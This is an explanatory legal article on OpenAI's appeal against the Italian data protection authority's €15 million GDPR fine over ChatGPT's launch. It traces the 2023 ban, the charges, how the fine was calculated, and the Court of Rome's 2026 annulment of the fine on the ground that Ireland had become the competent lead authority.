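# OpenAI's appeal against Italy's €15 million ChatGPT fine and the question of jurisdiction

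## ChatGPT's launch without an EU office, and the rules on which authority may act (2022 to January 2024)

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT. The judge held that the case belonged to Ireland's authority once OpenAI had a recognised establishment there, in February 2024. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

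OpenAI is an American company whose chatbot, ChatGPT, answers typed questions with text from a large language model. OpenAI trained the model mostly on text from the public internet, which contains a great deal of information about people who have never used ChatGPT, and also on users' conversations. The European Union's main law on personal data is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Each member state has an independent authority to enforce it, such as Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR in a joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

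When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no office in the EU. That raised two legal questions that are easily confused: whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI at all and, if it did, which country's authority had the legal power, known as competence, to handle the case.

### Whether the GDPR applies

Article 3 of the GDPR applies the law to the use of personal data in the context of a company's activities at an establishment in the EU. Its second paragraph extends the law to companies with no such establishment if their use of data relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay, or to monitoring how people behave there. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018* (2018) add that the test applies to each processing activity separately, so the GDPR can cover only some of a company's activities.

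OpenAI accepted that the GDPR had come to apply to ChatGPT but disputed the starting date. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, summarises the company's defence. OpenAI said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview with an English-only interface, had not expected it to become a consumer product and had not aimed it at Italy. On this view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service.

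The Garante replied that an offer is something a company makes and that the public's discovery of it is irrelevant, so it took the release date as the start. It argued that OpenAI meant to serve the whole world because the service was online, free and easy to use, and because OpenAI and its outside lawyers began their GDPR paperwork on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. The paperwork is weak evidence, since a company surprised by European demand would have done the same. But OpenAI started selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023 and had paying customers in Italy by March, so the disagreement is really about the first couple of months. Those months mattered because one of the charges concerned what OpenAI had failed to settle by launch day.

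### Which authority may act

Article 55 sets the general rule that each authority is competent on the territory of its own country. If that were the only rule, a company with customers across the EU could face a separate investigation in every member state.

Article 56 modifies this through a mechanism known as the one-stop-shop. If a company has its main or single establishment in a member state, that state's authority becomes the lead authority for the company's cross-border processing and its "sole interlocutor" on that processing. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if another EU office decides why and how to use the data and has the power to have those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead.

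"Cross-border processing" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers data use in the context of establishments in more than one member state, or in the context of a single EU establishment if it substantially affects people in more than one member state. Either way the definition presupposes an establishment in the EU. A company with millions of European users and no European office has no lead authority, and Article 55 leaves it answerable to each national authority separately. (In its 2024 decision the Garante did call OpenAI's processing cross-border, because it could affect people in several countries, but it agreed that Article 56 does not apply to a company without an EU establishment.)

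A lead authority cannot simply decide by itself. Article 60 lays down the procedure:

1. The lead authority shares the relevant information and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. An authority is concerned if, for example, the processing substantially affects people who live in its country, or if someone has lodged a complaint with it.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection".
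3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it with a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority.
5. If nobody objects, the draft binds all of them, and the lead authority adopts it and notifies the company.

There are exceptions. An authority can ask to keep a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, though the lead authority then has three weeks to decide whether to take it over. In an emergency, Article 66 allows an authority concerned to adopt provisional measures that apply on its own territory for up to three months.

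The Garante's role therefore depends on whether a company has an EU office. The Garante could investigate and fine OpenAI in its own name if the company had no such office. If OpenAI had an office in Dublin as its single EU establishment, the Irish regulator would draft the decision and the Garante could comment on it.

### What happens when an office appears in the middle of a case

The GDPR contains no rule for a company that opens its first EU office while an authority is already investigating it. On 30 April 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB to fill this gap by saying when an authority's competence becomes fixed, so that later changes no longer matter. They suggested the arrival of a complaint, the opening of an investigation, the start of the decision-making procedure, or the decision that closes the case. On 9 July 2019 the EDPB answered in its *Opinion 8/2019 on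 the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) that competence becomes fixed with the decision that closes the case.

Paragraph 16, on the scope of the opinion, became the most contested passage in the Italian case. In it, the Board wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", since an infringement must last for some time if a change of establishment is to happen during it. The Board took its definitions from the European Court of Human Rights. A "continuing" infringement is an act or omission that lasts over a period, and a "continuous" one consists of several acts that each contain the elements of the same or a similar offence. The Italian terms are *continuativa* and *continuata*, and "continuing infringement" can be used for both. The opinion has no separate passage on infringements that were already complete before the new establishment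 existed.

The Board described Article 56(1) as *lex specialis*, a special rule that takes priority over the general competence rule in Article 55 whenever its conditions are met.

Section 4.3.2 covers a company that creates a main or single establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) after having none there. The Board wrote that a company that does this during a procedure can benefit from the one-stop-shop. "Every pending proceeding" then passes to the authority of the country where the establishment is, which becomes the lead authority and continues under Article 60 in cooperation with the other authorities. The first authority loses its role "at the moment such a change becomes effective and demonstrated". These paragraphs do not repeat the remark about continuing infringements.

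Competence can still move until an authority has reached a final decision. The Board preferred this cut-off partly because it is easy to check, and partly because it lowers the risk that two authorities both think they are in charge, or that none does. It also noted that the new lead authority can enforce its decision more easily, since the company now has an establishment on its territory. The drafting is slightly awkward for a case like OpenAI's, because Section 4.3.2 refers to a final decision by the *lead* authority, and a company has no lead authority until it has an EU establishment.

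According to the EDPB, a transfer to a new lead authority does not mean that the first authority lacked competence when it acted. The first authority's acts keep their value, and the new lead authority can use the evidence the first one gathered. To guard against forum shopping, the practice of picking an office location to get a preferred regulator, the Board says the company must prove that its main establishment is real and was set up "with a lasting purpose". The authorities are supposed to check this.

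An opinion like this one has less legal force than the binding decisions the Board takes in disputes between authorities. But if a competent authority does not follow an opinion, Article 65 of the GDPR lets any other authority concerned, or the European Commission, bring the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

### From the launch to the Italian ban

In its first months, ChatGPT grew much faster than OpenAI did. The company later told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and was handling requests from many data protection authorities at once.

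On 20 March 2023 a bug caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also have exposed some ChatGPT Plus subscribers' names, email addresses, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of their credit cards. The incident lasted about nine hours and involved 1.2% of the subscribers active during that time, 440 of them in Italy.

The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify the competent authority of a breach that puts people at risk. On 23 March, within the deadline, OpenAI notified the Irish DPC but not the Garante, and included a country-by-country count of the users who might have been affected. OpenAI later explained that it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary as its only EU establishment, and had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the information on to its counterparts. It incorporated the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March,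 but the DPC did not recognise it as an establishment for GDPR purposes until 15 February 2024.

The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative. Chiara (2025) recounts in the *European Data Protection Law Review* that, after OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident, the Garante's president ordered an immediate temporary limitation on the processing of Italian users' data. The order, dated 30 March, amounted to a ban on ChatGPT in Italy. Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about how it used their data, that it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT produced false statements about people, and that nothing stopped children from signing up. According to IRIS, a legal bulletin of the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI blocked access from Italy and told the Garante it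 was willing to cooperate.

### The conditions for lifting the ban

The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the ban in exchange for nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April. Among other things it had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users;
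- give people in Italy tools to object to that use, and to have false information about them corrected or, failing that, erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users in Italy for their age before letting them in.

An eighth measure required a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. The last required an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May. The campaign was to tell the public that OpenAI had probably collected their data for training and that they could ask OpenAI to erase it. OpenAI had to agree the content with the Garante beforehand.

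OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out the first seven measures. The Garante announced the same day that ChatGPT was back in Italy, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The order of 11 April had expressly kept the investigation open, so ChatGPT's return did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law before the ban.

On 15 May OpenAI told the Garante that for the campaign it had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, paid notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and a page on its website. It also proposed making an educational video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition", because OpenAI had gone ahead without first agreeing anything with it. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and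 radio. In June the Garante answered that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called the affair a misunderstanding. It said that it had no marketing department at the time and that the order already contained the main points of the campaign.

Meanwhile the Garante continued its investigation, sending OpenAI written questions in April and October 2023. In its November reply, OpenAI said that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It also supplied an undated assessment of why it had a legitimate interest in using personal data for training. The missing date mattered because the Garante wanted to know whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis before launching ChatGPT.

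### The charges of January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges. Apart from the one about the campaign, they concerned the state of affairs on 30 March 2023, the day of the ban. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March bug, although the incident involved Italian users and there was no EU establishment to bring the one-stop-shop into play;
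- failed to show that it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it began, the earliest dated document being a draft of 24 February 2023;
- published a privacy policy only in English, in a place where people could miss it before signing up, with nothing for non-users and no clear statement to users that their conversations served as training material;
- had no system for checking users' ages, even though its terms admitted teenagers from the age of 13 with a parent's permission;
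- breached the GDPR's accuracy principle, because ChatGPT generated false information about people;
- failed to carry out the information campaign properly.

Some of these alleged violations were single failures on a specific date, such as the failure to notify the Garante. Others, such as the false statements about people, could still have been going on in January 2024. The Garante did not separate the two kinds in its charges. It did not need to, because OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment and Article 55 made the Garante competent for all of them on Italian territory. This remained the case for another twenty days.

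## Ireland becomes lead authority and Italy fines OpenAI all the same (February to December 2024)

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI Ireland took over from the American company OpenAI OpCo as the provider of ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It also became the controller of their data, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for it. OpenAI had announced the change by email at the end of 2023, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* (2024), a few weeks before the Garante brought its charges. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* said the move appeared to be an effort to reduce friction with European regulators. That may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI was already planning an Irish subsidiary before the Italian ban.

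The Irish DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's establishment from the same day, and so became the lead authority. By then the subsidiary had been registered for almost eleven months. The Garante said this was not enough, citing the "lasting purpose" test in the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which a bureaucratic act such as registering a company does not meet. OpenAI opened its Dublin office only in September 2023, and the American company still supplied ChatGPT to Europeans until February 2024.

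At a hearing before the Garante on 11 April 2024, OpenAI also said it had been established in Ireland since 15 February. The two sides therefore agreed on when Ireland became the lead authority, but the effect on cases that other authorities had already begun remained unresolved.

### What other authorities did with their cases

The Dutch data protection authority received a complaint about OpenAI on 4 October 2023, four months before the company had an Irish establishment for GDPR purposes. It transferred the complaint to Dublin on 2 April 2024 because the Irish authority was by then considered competent under Article 56, as the Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded when it closed the case.

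Austria's authority took the same approach to a complaint that noyb, a Vienna privacy campaign group, had filed in April 2024 about the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that on 23 May the authority tried to broker a settlement and said it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI had its main establishment. noyb asked it not to apply the one-stop-shop. This complaint is weaker evidence about pending cases because noyb filed it after the Irish establishment had been recognised.

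The EDPB had set up a taskforce on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian ban, to coordinate the national investigations. It approved its report on 23 May 2024. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis points out in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that the report contained only "preliminary views" and that the investigations were "still ongoing". He also quotes a footnote on competence, in which the taskforce wrote that pending proceedings "should be transferred" to the lead authority for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

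The footnote could help either side. It confirms that the Irish establishment affected investigations that were already open, which is what OpenAI needed. But it ties the transfer to continuing infringements, which left room for an authority to keep cases about infringements that had already ended, as the Garante did.

### How the Garante justified keeping part of the case

OpenAI answered the Italian charges in writing on 11 March 2024, almost a month after Ireland became lead authority. It said it would discuss any remaining accuracy problems in ChatGPT with the DPC. The Garante's published account, which is redacted, contains no similar objection to the other charges. In April OpenAI offered to run a new information campaign with the Garante, despite its move to Ireland.

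The Garante adopted its decision, number 755, on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. Section 5 deals with competence. The Garante reasoned as follows:

1. Article 55 made the Garante competent, for Italian territory, over what OpenAI did before 15 February 2024.
2. Under Opinion 8/2019, pending proceedings go to the new lead authority, but the first authority does not lose its competence retroactively.
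3. This rule on transfers applies only to continuing infringements. A case moves to the lead authority only if the infringement is still going on when the establishment appears.
4. If a company has committed several separate infringements, more than one authority can be competent, each for its own part. Each can fine the company, provided that it respects the principle of proportionality.
5. The Garante could therefore rule on every infringement that was finished before 15 February 2024 and was not of a continuing nature.

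The Garante's argument depends on step 3. The EDPB had written that the questions put to it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, but the Garante changed this to "esclusivamente" (exclusively). The Garante had also just acknowledged that, according to the opinion, any pending proceeding must go to the new lead authority. Its reading is still defensible, because the opinion never said what should happen to infringements that had already ended.

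The Garante also cited the EDPB's guidelines on calculating fines, under which penalties for separate acts are added together. The guidelines give its position little support, because they cover how an authority should set fines for several infringements, not whether two authorities may divide one pending case. The Tribunale di Roma later rejected this division of the case.

### Which charges stayed in Italy

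The Garante assigned a completion date to each infringement that it kept:

| Charge | Garante's classification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before launch | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9,000,000 |
| Inadequate privacy information | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9,000,000 |
| No age checks | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9,000,000 |
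| March 2023 bug not notified to the Garante | Finished on 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not properly carried out | Finished on 15 May 2023 | €5,680,000 |
| Whether "legitimate interest" is a valid basis for training | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |
| False statements about people | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |

The missing notification is the easiest infringement to classify, because it was complete when the 72-hour deadline ran out. The Garante rejected the explanation that OpenAI was about to set up an Irish company, since that company did not exist on the day of the bug. It held that OpenAI, without an EU establishment, should have notified the authority in every country whose residents were affected.

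The Garante split the charge about the legal basis for training in two. The GDPR requires a company to choose a basis before it starts using the data and to be able to prove that it did. At the hearing, OpenAI said that its privacy notice at launch had already cited legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. But its earliest dated assessment came almost three months after the launch, and the Garante concluded that nothing showed OpenAI had formally chosen a basis by 30 November 2022. That failure has a natural end date, but the question of whether legitimate interest justifies training on people's data recurs for as long as the training continues, so the Garante left that question to the DPC.

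The finding is therefore narrower than the Garante's announcement suggested. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". As Chiara notes, the Garante had shown only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis in time.

The Garante's dates are less convincing for the privacy information and the age checks. It treated both infringements as finished on launch day. But it examined the privacy policy of 14 March 2023, and when assessing the seriousness of the infringements, it gave their duration as four months, from the launch to the ban. By its own definition, an omission that lasts for a period of time is a continuing infringement. It could have argued more simply that both had ended in spring 2023, long before OpenAI had an Irish establishment.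 That would have satisfied its rule that only infringements still in progress move to the lead authority, but not its statement that it could keep only those "of a non-continuous nature".

OpenAI also contested the substance of both charges. It said that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work since 2016, and that a pop-up had told users from the start that its trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems. The Garante replied that an ordinary person would not understand from "improving" a service that their data would train a language model, and that people who had never used ChatGPT had no reason to look for OpenAI's research papers. It added that this defence conflicted with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it, since a company that expected an audience of specialists could hardly have been informing the general public.

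OpenAI partly won on age checks. It argued that Article 8 of the GDPR, on children's consent to online services, applies only when a company relies on consent, whereas OpenAI relied on its contract with users. The Garante accepted this and dropped the Article 8 charge. But it still found that OpenAI had breached the general duties to build data protection into a service (Articles 24 and 25), because the company's terms required teenagers to have a parent's permission and OpenAI had no means of checking that they did.

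On the remaining issue, accuracy, OpenAI pointed to its warnings to users and to a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest rate of false output among the main competitors. It also said that it was continuously developing its methods for improving accuracy. The Garante took this as a sign that the problem was unsolved and had still existed on 15 February 2024. It cited the EDPB taskforce's view that warnings help users interpret ChatGPT's output correctly but do not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. It then declared that it lacked competence on the point and ordered the file transferred to Ireland.

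In its press release *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024), the Garante invited the DPC to continue investigating any infringements that had not ended before OpenAI's European office opened.

### How the fine reached €15 million

For the more serious kind of infringement, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was $1,029,186,389, which the Garante converted to about €948.5 million, so the maximum fine was about €37.9 million. The €15 million fine was 1.58% of turnover and roughly two fifths of the maximum.

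The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for infringements involving the legal basis, the privacy information and the age checks. The Garante treated these as linked because they all arose from the way OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In such cases, Article 83(3) caps the total at the maximum for the most serious infringement, here the lack of transparency. The Garante rated the linked infringements as highly serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could include information about anyone in the country who appeared on the public web. The Garante did not treat the short duration as a mitigating factor, since the infringements had ended only because of the emergency ban.

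The Garante fined OpenAI €320,000 for the missing notification. It considered the violation minor because the bug affected few people in Italy, OpenAI fixed it quickly, and the company had notified an authority, though the wrong one.

The remaining €5.68 million was for the information campaign, a surprisingly large share for a dispute about newspaper notices and the lack of an agreement on their content. The Garante explained that it had allowed ChatGPT back into Italy on condition that OpenAI ran the campaign. It gave no weight to OpenAI's small size or the short deadline.

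OpenAI also argued that it could not be fined without proof of fault, citing a December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Garante answered that, under the same judgment, a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. It called OpenAI's negligence serious because the company had launched a service that used personal data on a worldwide scale without minimum safeguards. It treated OpenAI's competitive advantage from this as an aggravating factor and the improvements made after the ban as a mitigating one. According to the press release, the Garante also took OpenAI's cooperation into account when setting the fine. The decision does not show how the Garante calculated the three amounts from these considerations, so it is hard to tell how much each factor affected them.

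As well as fining OpenAI for the failure of its first information campaign, the Garante ordered a longer one, to run for six months on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had to submit a plan within 60 days and start the campaign within 45 days of the plan's approval. The campaign was to explain how OpenAI collected data from users and non-users for training, and how people could object or have their data erased. According to Chiara, the Garante had never before used its power to order such a campaign, which comes from Article 166(7) of Italy's privacy code.

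### Whether the fine was disproportionate

The Garante published its decision on 20 December 2024. The same day, OpenAI called it "disproportionate" and said it would appeal. In a statement carried by ABC News, OpenAI said the fine was "nearly 20 times the revenue we made in Italy during the relevant period", which implies revenue of roughly €750,000. OpenAI had given the Garante its Italian revenue for January to March 2023 at the April hearing, but the figure is redacted in the published decision.

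Both calculations can be correct because they compare the fine with different figures. The GDPR ties the maximum fine to worldwide turnover so that a fine can deter the company as a whole. Local revenue would be a poor basis for fining a service that most people use for free, because it wouldn't reliably reflect how many people the infringements affected. If OpenAI earned €750,000 in Italy while it had 1.8 million monthly users there, it earned about 40 cents per user, and nothing directly from the non-users whose data it had trained on.

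OpenAI's comparison concerns what it gained in Italy during the period the case covered. This is also relevant, since the Garante cited financial benefit as an aggravating factor, without putting a number on it. OpenAI denied gaining anything from the infringements. It also told the Garante that it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between the launch and the ban, and inferred that users had suffered no harm. The inference is weak because the Garante's complaint was that people had not been told enough to exercise their rights.

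A better argument for OpenAI follows from the Garante's own view of its competence. The Garante could act only for Italy, but it set the fine by reference to worldwide turnover. While OpenAI had no EU establishment, the authorities of all 27 member states could in principle have done the same. Twenty-seven fines of €15 million would have come to €405 million, about 43% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. No other country had fined OpenAI over the launch, so this remained hypothetical, but it shows that 1.58% of turnover is a heavier fine than it looks when it covers only one country.

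Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, also questioned the amount, which he found uncomfortably close to the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that critics accuse of mass biometric surveillance. The comparison is not quite fair to the Garante, because €20 million is the maximum the GDPR allows for a company as small as Clearview, while OpenAI's fine was well below the maximum it faced. Christakis still considered the underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits" and saw a clear disregard for basic data protection requirements at launch.

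OpenAI could have ended the dispute over the fine by paying half of it, €7.5 million, within 60 days, but it went to court instead.

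## The appeal and the Court of Rome's judgment (2025 to March 2026)

OpenAI's American company, OpenAI OpCo, appealed to the Tribunale di Roma. The court registered the appeal as case 4785/2025 and assigned it to a single judge, Damiana Colla. The Avvocatura Generale dello Stato, the Italian government's legal service, defended the Garante. OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine and the new information campaign or, failing that, to reduce the fine.

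### The ten grounds of appeal

OpenAI contested almost every part of the decision. Its ten grounds fall into four groups:

- Grounds 1 and 2 concerned competence. OpenAI's main argument was that Articles 55 and 56 of the GDPR required the Garante to hand the whole case to Ireland. Its fallback was that the infringements were continuing ones even as the Garante itself described them, so they belonged to Ireland on the Garante's own theory.
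- Ground 3 concerned whether and when the GDPR applied. OpenAI said the Garante had misapplied Article 3 and had not properly explained why the law covered ChatGPT from launch day.
- Grounds 4 to 8 disputed the five infringements one at a time: the missing notification, the legal basis for training, the privacy information, the age checks and the first information campaign. On the campaign, OpenAI also invoked the principles of legality and determinacy, which require the law to define clearly and in advance what it punishes.
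- Grounds 9 and 10 concerned the penalties. OpenAI called the fine unlawful and unfair, and the second campaign disproportionate, unreasonable and inadequately explained.

OpenAI could have won part of the case on ground 2 even if ground 1 had failed. The Garante had come close to conceding that the inadequate privacy information and missing age checks were continuing infringements, because it counted four months of them. It would have been much harder to call a missed 72-hour deadline a continuing infringement.

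### The suspension of the fine in March 2025

A company that appeals against a fine may still have to pay it during the case, so OpenAI asked the court to suspend the decision. On 12 February 2025 the judge scheduled a hearing for 19 March to consider only that request. The Garante filed its defence five days before the hearing and asked her to uphold the decision in full.

Her order of 21 March suspended the €15 million fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount within 60 days of receiving the order. The guarantee had to come from a leading bank or insurer and be payable on first demand, meaning the guarantor would have to pay when asked, without first disputing whether OpenAI owed the money. OpenAI provided it on 22 May. The other penalty, the information campaign, needed no ruling because filing the appeal had suspended it automatically.

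This arrangement, which did not decide the merits of the case, let OpenAI keep its money during the appeal and ensured that the Italian state could collect the fine if OpenAI lost.

The judge first planned to decide the case at a hearing on 17 December 2025, after the parties had exchanged written arguments. She then postponed the hearing to 18 March 2026 so that the lawyers could argue the case orally, and she read out her ruling that day.

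### The arguments on competence

In its first ground of appeal, OpenAI argued that only a lead authority can establish and punish infringements in cross-border processing. Ireland's DPC had been its lead authority since at least 15 February 2024. OpenAI interpreted Opinion 8/2019 to mean that Ireland takes over any case in which the first authority has not yet reached a final decision. The company submitted documents showing that several other authorities had sent their files on ChatGPT to the DPC.

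OpenAI also attacked the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing infringements. It argued that the distinction has no basis in the wording of Articles 55 and 56 and would deprive the one-stop-shop of much of its practical effect. It also argued that the distinction would give each authority too much discretion, because an authority could keep a case by describing the infringement as finished.

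The Garante answered that it had punished only infringements that had ended before 15 February 2024. It argued that OpenAI had no lead authority at the time, so the one-stop-shop could not apply to them. It stood by its narrower reading of Opinion 8/2019 and pointed out that it had sent the files on continuing infringements to Ireland.

Both sides relied on the same maxim, *tempus regit actum* ("the time governs the act"), under which the law in force when an act takes place governs that act. They derived it from Article 11 of the *preleggi*, the general provisions that precede Italy's Civil Code, which says that laws apply only to the future. But they disagreed about which act counted:

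- For OpenAI it was the Garante's decision. On 2 November 2024 OpenAI had a lead authority, so the Garante was no longer competent.
- For the Garante it was the infringement. The infringements it had kept were finished, by its own dates, between 30 November 2022 and 15 May 2023, when OpenAI had no lead authority.

The Garante argued that a decision imposing a penalty only establishes that an infringement took place, so the law in force at the time of the infringement applies.

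Each version applies to a different kind of rule. Whether conduct was unlawful normally depends on the law at the time of the conduct, while an authority normally follows the procedural rules in force when it acts. The disagreement was therefore about whether to treat competence as a matter of procedure or as part of the law governing the infringement.

### Why the judge agreed with OpenAI

The GDPR does not address changes of establishment during a case, so Colla relied on Opinion 8/2019. She classed the opinion as soft law, which is not a primary source of EU law but is an authoritative guide to interpretation for courts and authorities. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) goes further and says the Garante was "bound to follow" the opinion. The judge did not use those words, but the result was much the same, because she found the fine unlawful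 for breaking the one-stop-shop rules as the GDPR and the opinion together define them.

She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, but held that it should have transferred the case as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland on 15 February, and then taken part through the cooperation procedure. OpenAI had registered its Irish subsidiary in March 2023. If registration had been enough, the DPC would have been responsible for the case before the Garante brought its charges. Because the judge used the date of recognition instead, she could treat the Garante's proceedings as valid when they began and unlawful only in how they ended.

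The Garante's defence depended on reading paragraph 16 of the opinion as covering only continuing infringements. The judge held that the word "mainly" in that paragraph is enough to rule out this reading. She added that the Board used the word because, as the paragraph explains, an infringement has to last for some time for a change of establishment to occur. She took this to mean that such changes are statistically more likely to affect cases about continuing infringements, but can also affect a case about a finished one if the authority has not yet decided it.

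Her first point is hard to answer. The second is weaker, because an authority can spend years investigating a single missed deadline, and a company can open an office during that time. The Board's explanation makes more sense if it was thinking of an office that opens while the infringement is still going on. That gives the Garante's reading some support, but "mainly" still doesn't mean "only".

Judge Colla adopted the Board's view that the final decision is the cut-off, along with its reasons. The Garante decided more than eight months after Ireland became the lead authority, so on this test it was clearly too late. She also changed the Board's awkward reference to a final decision by the *lead* authority to one by "a supervisory authority", which makes the test fit a company in OpenAI's position.

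A court normally asks whether an authority had the power to act before it asks whether the authority acted correctly. Under the Garante's theory, the judge would have had to decide whether each infringement was finished or continuing, which is part of the merits, before she could say which authority was competent. She considered this the wrong way round. She also thought it would create the uncertainty that the EU rules are meant to prevent, since the duration of an infringement is not always clear.

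She also cited Article 34(2) of Italy's code of administrative procedure, which forbids a court to rule on administrative powers that an authority has not yet exercised. Ireland had not yet decided anything about these infringements, so a Roman court that classified them would have been settling part of Ireland's case in advance. (The code is written for Italy's administrative courts, whereas this was a civil case, but the judge treated the principle as relevant.)

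Competence always depends on some facts, and Colla herself had to determine when OpenAI acquired an Irish establishment. But both sides agreed on that date, and it had nothing to do with what OpenAI was accused of. The duration of the infringements was part of the accusation, and the Garante's own trouble in classifying the privacy information and the age checks suggests that Colla's concern was justified. Apart from *tempus regit actum*, this is probably the main point of principle between the two sides. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article critical of the judgment, takes the opposite view that who can act should depend on whether an infringement was over.

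If the type of infringement decided which authority was competent, a company accused of several infringements could face several authorities at once, with gaps or overlaps between them. The judge noted that this had happened here, since the Garante sent only part of the file to Ireland. For example, the Garante split the charge about the legal basis for training between itself and the DPC.

Colla found Article 11 of the *preleggi* irrelevant because it deals with one law replacing another. The GDPR and the 2018 decree that adapted Italian law to it were both in force from the launch of ChatGPT to the fine. The only change was factual. OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU, and the Board had already said what follows from such a change. This reasoning ruled out the Garante's version of *tempus regit actum*. It also makes OpenAI's version unnecessary, since OpenAI had relied on Article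 11 too.

**Other authorities had sent their files to Ireland.** Finally, the judge found confirmation in the fact that other European authorities, which she did not name, had opened cases about the same conduct and then handed them to the DPC. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a commentary by an Italian law firm, calls this fact "worth more than a thousand arguments". That seems too strong, because the transfers could not make the Garante's reading wrong. They show how other authorities understood the rules, or perhaps that they were glad to hand over a difficult case. They also show that the judge's solution was workable and that Italy was the exception.

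### The exceptions the judge considered

The judge checked whether any limit on a lead authority's competence could allow the fine to stand. She considered the GDPR's exceptions for cases confined to one country (Article 56(2)) and for urgent provisional measures (Article 66). She added that another authority can act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case, citing the EU Court of Justice's judgment in case C-645/19, *Facebook Ireland and Others*.

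She found, with little explanation, that none of these exceptions applied. The two in the GDPR are easy to exclude. ChatGPT was available across the EU, so the case did not affect Italians alone, and a fine imposed almost two years after the launch was neither provisional nor urgent. The exception from the Facebook case would have required the DPC to decide not to handle the case, and the judge found that this had not happened.

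She then considered two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court for civil and criminal cases. In September 2023 (order no. 27189), the court accepted that the Garante could impose penalties in a cross-border case where an Italian company had processed the data and made its own decisions about them. In February 2022 (judgment no. 3952), it held that the Garante could act against a foreign company, even one based outside the EU, if the company had a stable organisation in Italy and processed the data in the context of real activity there, however small. Colla concluded that both rulings depended on a presence in Italy, which OpenAI did not have.

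For this reason, ADVANT Nctm sees the judgment as part of a consistent line of case law. But the two rulings add little. If the Garante could act only against companies with a presence in Italy, it could not lawfully have opened proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024, but the judge had just said it could. The rulings are better understood as showing that OpenAI had no separate link to Italy that might have kept the case there after Ireland took over.

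### What the court ordered

The operative part of the judgment, the part that has legal effect, contains three orders. The court:

- annulled the Garante's decision number 755 of 2 November 2024;
- declared the €15 million guarantee to be without effect;
- left each side to pay its own legal costs, for the suspension proceedings as well as the main case.

In Italy the losing side normally pays the winner's costs. The judge departed from this because the legal questions were new and OpenAI had won on a preliminary point.

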